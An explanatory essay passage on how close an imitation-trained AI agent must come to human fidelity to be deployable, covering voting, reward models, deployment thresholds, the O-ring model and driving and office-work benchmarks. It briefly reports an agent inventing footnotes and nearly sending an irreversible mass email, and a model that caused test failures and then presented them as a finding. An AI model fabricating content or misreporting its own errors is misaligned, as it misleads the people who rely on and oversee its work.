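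The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple judge is easier to learn from limited data, and practice then only has to search among policies that the judge scores highly. The direct method has to learn the harder skill of writing in one step. A reward model much smaller than the language model worked about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging was simpler here.

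The explanation also predicts that practice should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers first tested this with two-word summaries, where writing is about as simple as judging, and practice added only about one percentage point. They then scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a particular human summary. A judge has to know that summary to apply this standard, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Practice added nothing in this test. In the original task, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the amount of data changed.

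These experiments used only one kind of task, small models, and human preferences instead of demonstrations, but Swamy and colleagues argue that the reasoning extends to imitation. It seems to fit the insurance office, where a supervisor can often see that a settlement is unfair without being able to negotiate a better one. An agent could learn from the supervisor's verdicts what it failed to learn from the handler's files.

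### Three votes at every step

Voting leaves the agent unchanged. Suppose the office asks three agents for each choice and takes the majority answer. If each is right 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 percent. The share of 40-choice claims with no errors rises from 67 percent to almost 99.

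Now suppose that some choices mislead all three agents at once. Each agent is still right 99 percent of the time.

| Share of each agent's errors that all three make together | Majority wrong | 40-choice claims with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 99% |
| A tenth | 0.12% | 95% |
| Half | 0.51% | 82% |
| All | 1% | 67% |

If only a tenth of the errors are common to all, the majority is already wrong four times as often. More voters do not solve this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N voters who are right as

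p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N,

where p is each voter's accuracy and ρ the correlation between any two of them. As N grows, this approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero. By this measure, any number of voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth no more than ten independent ones.

Real models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models agree more on wrong answers, as do models from the same developer. More varied groups do a little better. On one broad test of knowledge, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts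 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that the majority answer was wrong on 9.0 percent of questions for varied groups and 9.9 percent for other groups of similar ability.

Voting among several attempts by one model works when the model's errors are mostly random. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems. But agents trained to copy one claims handler from her files would all lack whatever those files fail to teach, and voting among them would not reveal the gap.

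### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

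The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, along with the strategy, the current position and the previous move. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the same kind of decomposition, explains that discarding the history removes errors that build up in the context. For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer takes the rest, the right one wins with probability

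p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 when the model is right 99 percent of the time, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The next table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle, for a 95 percent chance of no errors.

| Error rate of a single answer | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
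|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |

A model that is a hundred times less accurate needs only about three times as many votes. Without voting, even the best of these models would have almost no chance of finishing. Where voting works, a model with low fidelity at each step needs more votes but can still finish the job.

When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the system solved the puzzle without an error. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with around 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Discarding answers helped most with errors that repeated across votes on the same step. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. Both were wrong much more often when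 the researchers accepted long and badly formatted answers.

One step took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. If the most likely answer at that step had been wrong, more votes would have made failure more certain. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes, so that a quirk in one wording does not skew every vote.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step is small, and a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Voting is harder to apply to an insurance claim, which has no agreed list of steps, or to letters to customers, because two good letters will not match word for word.

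### How good does the first copy have to be?

None of these remedies needs to start from a near-perfect copy. Reinforcement learning raised a robot's success rate on one task from 22 to 68 percent, on-policy distillation started from students that failed about two-fifths of their mathematics problems, and voting could in principle correct the errors of a model that gets one step in ten wrong. This evidence contradicts the hypothesis that a copy is of little use until it almost matches the original, at least when the builder can keep training it or combine its answers.

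But the copy has to be good enough to begin with. Voting fails wherever a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Reinforcement learning that rewards only finished tasks needs some successes to learn from, and Amin and colleagues note that their robots' simple way of exploring is reasonable only if the copy already acts sensibly. A robot that succeeds one time in five will have about 120 successes in 600 attempts, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 will probably have none.

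Compounding error makes this starting level depend on the length of the task. Suppose that any error ruins a 1,000-step task.

| Error rate per step | Chance of success | Successes expected in 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.03 |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 221 |

An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has almost no successes to learn from, while one with 99.9 percent has plenty. A small gain in fidelity can therefore determine whether later training works at all, which is a weaker form of the hypothesis. Developers can lower the fidelity needed by starting with shorter tasks, rewarding partial progress or having a person step in. DAgger needs no successes, because the demonstrator can say what the agent should do next however badly it has done.

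The hypothesis is most plausible for mistakes that none of the remedies can detect. If the agent pays a fraudulent claim and nobody ever discovers the fraud, reinforcement learning treats the payment as a success. If the handler would have missed the fraud too, she can't correct the agent, and other copies of her will also vote to pay. Later training and voting don't improve such decisions, so their quality depends on the judgement in the original recordings and how accurately the agent copied it.

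## How close is close enough to deploy?

After training an agent, correcting it and measuring its success rate, an office still has to decide whether to use it. The decision depends on what a success is worth, what a failure costs, what checking the agent's work costs, and what the office would do without the agent.

### The deployment threshold

Suppose a correctly settled claim is worth V to the insurance office, a botched one costs it L, and checking costs c per claim. If the agent settles a share p of claims correctly, its average value per claim is

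pV − (1 − p)L − c.

If the alternative is to leave the claims unsettled, at a value of zero, the agent is worth using when

p > (L + c)/(V + L).

With V = 100, L = 900 and c = 0, the threshold is 90 percent. If any error ruins a claim and the agent cannot repair its errors, it needs about 99.5 percent accuracy per step to reach that threshold on a 20-step claim, and about 99.95 percent on a 200-step claim. The table shows what agents of different accuracy are worth on 20-step claims.

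| Accuracy per step | Claims settled correctly | Value per claim if a failure costs nothing | Value per claim if a failure costs 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 36 | −542 |
| 99% | 82% | 82 | −82 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 90 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98 | 80 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.8 | 98 |

The last column fits the hypothesis that a copy is worth little until it almost matches the original, but the hypothesis fails when failures do no harm. In the last column, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step does more harm than good, while one with 99.9 percent provides most of the value of a perfect agent. When failures do no harm, the same two agents are worth 82 and 98.

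The office's decision about whether to deploy changes suddenly at the threshold, but the agent's value rises smoothly through zero there. An agent just above the threshold is therefore barely worth having.

The threshold for deploying an agent is usually higher when a person could do the work instead. Suppose a handler settles 98 percent of claims correctly and costs 30 per claim. Her work has a net value of 50 per claim, and a free agent must settle 95 percent correctly to match that. At three in the morning, when no handler is available, 90 percent is enough.

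### Cheap checks and reversible errors

A check that catches nothing only adds cost, which raises the threshold. A useful check reduces the average loss from a failure, because the office discards bad settlements before they go out. If a check catches 90 percent of failures, L falls from 900 to 90. The next table lists the thresholds for several arrangements, with V still at 100.

| Arrangement | Threshold | Accuracy needed per step, 20 steps | Accuracy needed per step, 200 steps |
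|---|---|---|---|
| No check; a failure costs 900 | 90% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| No check; the office can undo a failure for 100 | 50% | 96.6% | 99.65% |
| A check costing 5 catches 90% of failures | 50% | 96.6% | 99.65% |
| A check costing 5 catches every failure | 5% | 86.1% | 98.5% |
| A check costing 60 catches every failure | 60% | 97.5% | 99.74% |

If checks are cheap and always correct, the office can profit from an agent that fails nine times in ten. Someone who asks for a program and has a reliable automatic test for it is in this position. But no agent is worth using if checking a claim costs more than the 100 the claim is worth.

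Checking an agent's work often takes more effort than it seems to. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from supplied data and gave it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. The result was readable, but it had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch. He also asked an AI agent to move a finished article onto a publishing site. The agent made up the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The footnotes could be fixed in a few minutes before the article went out, but nobody could have recalled the emails. An office can sometimes set a much lower threshold for deployment if it reserves one irreversible step for a person.

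### When every task has to go well

So far the agent has done a whole job alone. Most jobs combine the work of several people, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of what happens when one of them is slightly worse than the others. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, output is

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

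where each q is the quality of one task, between 0 and 1, and Y is the share of the best possible output that the team produces. If each q is the probability of doing that task without error, this is the same multiplication as for an agent that must get every step right.

A team of ten produces 90 percent of the maximum if every member works at a quality of 0.99, but only 60 percent if every member works at 0.95. Adding workers cannot make up for low quality, since a second mediocre engineer does not fix the first one's faulty seal. A person's slight weakness also reduces output more in a better or more valuable team. If the quality of one task drops from 1 to 0.95 in a project worth $1 million, the loss is $50,000, however little that worker earns. Kremer used this to explain why firms put their best workers together and why small differences in skill can go with large differences in pay.

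Average quality is also misleading because the task qualities multiply. If an agent does nine tasks at 99 percent quality and one at 30 percent, its average quality is 92 percent, but its output is 27 percent of the maximum.

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to workers who can hand some of their tasks to machines. Automating one task gives a worker more time for the others. Suppose a claims handler divides her day between reading files and negotiating, and does both at a quality of 0.9, so her output is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If an agent reads the files and she negotiates all day, the quality of her negotiating might rise to 0.97. The agent then improves the result if its own quality is above 0.81/0.97, or about 0.835, so it can be noticeably worse than she is at reading files and still be useful. To replace her completely, it would need an average quality of about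 0.9 on both tasks.

They also find that tasks sometimes have to be automated in bundles, even when machines improve smoothly. This could happen, for example, if automating one task frees too little time to be useful but automating several frees an afternoon. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) quotes a further result, that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

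The O-ring model is harsh because it assumes that nobody repairs poor work. If a senior colleague catches most of the misread files, the qualities no longer simply multiply, just as a slip matters less when the walker can get back onto his path. The model describes a rocket launch well but doesn't fit a newspaper, where an editor corrects the copy and a dull article on page six doesn't harm the front page.

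### The standard for driving

Driving has an unusually clear human standard. *TeraSim* (2025) puts the average human driver at 1.86 crashes per million miles, or one in about 540,000 miles. At 30 miles an hour and ten decisions a second, that is one crash in roughly 650 million decisions. Drivers make mistakes more often than that, but few lead to crashes because drivers correct nearly all of their own mistakes and other drivers react in time to many of the rest.

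*TeraSim* also tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, a rate at which it would complete about 96 percent of ten-mile trips without a crash. That success rate would be impressive for a robot stacking cups, but the average human driver completes about 99.998 percent of such trips, and the software crashed about 2,000 times as often. Its crash rate on real roads may differ, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much here.

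Waymo's driverless taxis have a much better safety record than human drivers. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Human Progress quotes its results by crash type, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. A separate analysis of 25.3 million miles used insurance claims (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026). In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published an independent study, described by TechSpot and Streetsblog USA (2026).

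| Data | What it counts | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% |
| | Single-vehicle crashes | 93% |
| | Crashes with pedestrians | 92% |
| | Crashes with cyclists | 82% |
| Insurance claims | Claims for injury | 92% |
| | Claims for property damage | 88% |
| IIHS | Crashes that injured someone | 81% |
| | All crashes | 68% |

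The independent study agrees in direction with the first, and it carries extra weight because the first comes from Waymo. Its results vary by city. Streetsblog USA gives a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and suggests that police there may record crashes differently. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven few miles, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and finds a result in the same direction as the comparison of rates.

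These results show that a machine can meet a very strict standard, but they are weak evidence of how closely it has to copy people. Waymo's system relies only partly on imitation. It has sensors that people lack, such as laser rangefinders, and its engineers build in much that recordings of human driving could not supply. The human standard is also an average that includes drunk drivers, whose risk rises steeply the more they drink, so a perfect copy of a careful, sober driver would also beat that average.

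Strict standards take a lot of evidence to confirm. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in N attempts, a tester needs about 3N attempts without a failure. The insurance office's 90 percent threshold would require about 30 claims without a failure, and the average driver's crash rate would require 1.6 million miles without a crash. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is more than enough to assess ordinary crashes, but less conclusive for the rarest and worst ones.

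### The standard for office work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work and judged them by the standard it applies to its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee would and had one attempt per task, with no human help.

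The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had handed it in. The requirements the models missed were also often the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the test runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

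*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two newer ones in its title, met the employee standard either. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65 percent of the time, it would meet all ten about 1 percent of the time. Even at 90 percent, it would meet all ten only about 35 percent of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a model can meet most requirements on average and still complete no tasks.

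Hong and colleagues add that work can fall short and still be helpful, but a person has to evaluate it and fix each mistake. One task, making basic charts, now fully meets the standard. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped chart-making from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard a paying client would accept. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the index's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Among newer models, GPT-5.5 did so on 6.3 percent, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and Fable 5 on 15.8 percent, partly because the software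 around the models improved. Each project is scored pass or fail, but the total rises a few points at a time because the projects differ in difficulty.

### Does usefulness arrive suddenly?

The same thing happens when jobs differ in length. Suppose an office has jobs of every length from 10 to 10,000 steps, with a third under 100 steps, a third between 100 and 1,000, and a third over 1,000. Each job needs a 90 percent success rate, and any error ruins it.

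| Error rate per step | Longest job the agent can do | Share of jobs open to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 steps | 1% |
| 0.1% | 105 steps | 34% |
| 0.01% | 1,053 steps | 67% |
| 0.001% | All of them | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the agent usable for about another third of the jobs, so its usefulness to the whole office grows steadily. Only someone with a single kind of job would see a sudden jump, as with the robot and the lockbox.

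*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines whether AI as a whole might make such a jump. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a person can. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Two of the arguments the paper considers are directly relevant to thresholds.

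According to the *payoff threshold* argument, smooth technical progress can produce a sudden change in value. Boats, for example, may improve gradually until they can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people who can see a large payoff will spend heavily to reach it early. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gun makers would then pay almost a hundred times as much to build such a gun, and the first buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Bullet speed would jump without a similar jump in value for money. AI Impacts admits that this argument is theoretical and its support uncertain. Its one example is nuclear weapons, which were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

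The reply fits imperfect copies quite well, because an office can pay to make a mediocre agent reliable enough to deploy. It can run the agent several times at every step and take a vote, or have a person review each claim. The first useful agents would then be expensive, and the benefit would grow as they became cheaper. The reply fits less well where no amount of spending would make the agent accurate enough, as with decisions that every copy gets wrong in the same way.

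The *human-competition threshold* argument is that people do most of the work now, so a machine that goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better could suddenly become much more valuable. This doesn't require any special level of ability in nature. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill, so there is no single level to pass, and that even compared with one person, a machine will be better at some tasks and worse at others. The group notes that this answer is weaker when someone has to hire either the person or the machine. It would reconsider if evidence showed that human abilities lie very close together in some important respect.

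Another argument is that software is easy to copy, so the first adequate agent could be working in thousands of offices within a week. AI Impacts replies that a slightly worse version would usually be in wide use already. That is true of a music player, but not of a self-driving car that was too dangerous to run without a human driver the year before. Even so, Waymo's service has grown gradually. eWeek reports that its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Each new city required its own cars, permission and evidence.

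AI Impacts finds all of these arguments weak, though not decisively so, and considers the question open. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. In Filan's 2021 interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace, who runs the group, says its search found ten clear cases in which one advance outdid a century of earlier progress. The group did not search in a way that would show how common such cases are.

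### Broken wheelbarrows

How quickly machines overtake people depends on how much people differ in ability. Filan lists how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to the level of the best people or beyond.

| Task | Years |
|---|---|
| Recognising images in the ImageNet collection | 3 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 21 |
| Chess | 30 |
| Go | 30 |
| English draughts | 38 |

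In Go, progress from a good amateur's level to the top took about half of the 30 years. The ImageNet figure is uncertain because few people have taken the test and, as Grace notes, their results depend on how bored they get looking at dogs.

Filan finds the long crossings puzzling, since people's minds are much more like each other than like anything else. He would be surprised to find a fish that was better at mathematics than his friend but worse than himself. One possible explanation, Grace suggests, is that people are like wheelbarrows that share a design but vary enormously in how well they move things, because each is broken in its own way. If so, there is a perfect level of function that nobody reaches, and people fall short of it by different numbers of defects.

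If small defects in a shared design can separate a beginner from a champion, then a copy with a few extra defects could be far less able than the person it copies. But it could still be useful, just as people use slightly broken wheelbarrows every day. There are players at every level between beginner and champion, and employers pay people at many levels of skill. The defects that make the human range wide therefore also give an improving machine many intermediate levels of skill at which it can be useful.

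Machines now cross parts of the range much faster than they did in chess. Mantell and Stewart report results on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires long chains of decisions. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty level. At the hardest level, the best model wins 20 percent, while top players win an estimated 85 percent. Models can therefore seem either to have become capable suddenly or to be not yet capable, depending on the level tested.

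### Helping a person or replacing one

To replace a person outright, a machine has to be adequate at every part of the job. AI Impacts points out that by then it may be far better than people at some parts. A car that is safe enough to drive alone everywhere might be much better than any person at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump as soon as such cars became common. But people can often use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job. Drivers used computers to navigate long before any car could drive itself. This doesn't work for every strength, because if a computer could react very fast but not steer safely, there would be no way to combine its speed with a person's steering.

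Dividing the cases is often the easiest way to use an agent that falls below the threshold. Suppose the office's agent correctly settles all of 500 routine claims and 60 percent of 500 difficult ones. Its overall success rate is 80 percent, so at V = 100 and L = 900 the office would lose 100,000 by giving it all 1,000 claims. If the agent takes only the routine claims, the office gains 50,000 and its handlers spend their time on the rest. The sorting need not be perfect, since if 25 difficult claims are mistakenly classed as routine, the agent gets about ten of them wrong and the gain is still 42,500.

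As an agent takes over more of a job, the work left for people may change. Epoch AI's researcher gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If a model became better than the staff at writing questions in advance, success would depend more on understanding those questions and asking good follow-ups during the conversation. He thinks bottlenecks can keep shifting like this for a surprisingly long time, and that people who describe a job as "just" one task will expect it to be automated too soon.

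Even partial use requires a minimum level of fidelity, because a person has to be able to take over in time and at a reasonable cost. A claims handler can review a doubtful settlement the next morning, but a passenger reading a newspaper cannot take the wheel half a second before a collision. A driverless taxi therefore has to meet nearly the full standard before its first paying trip.
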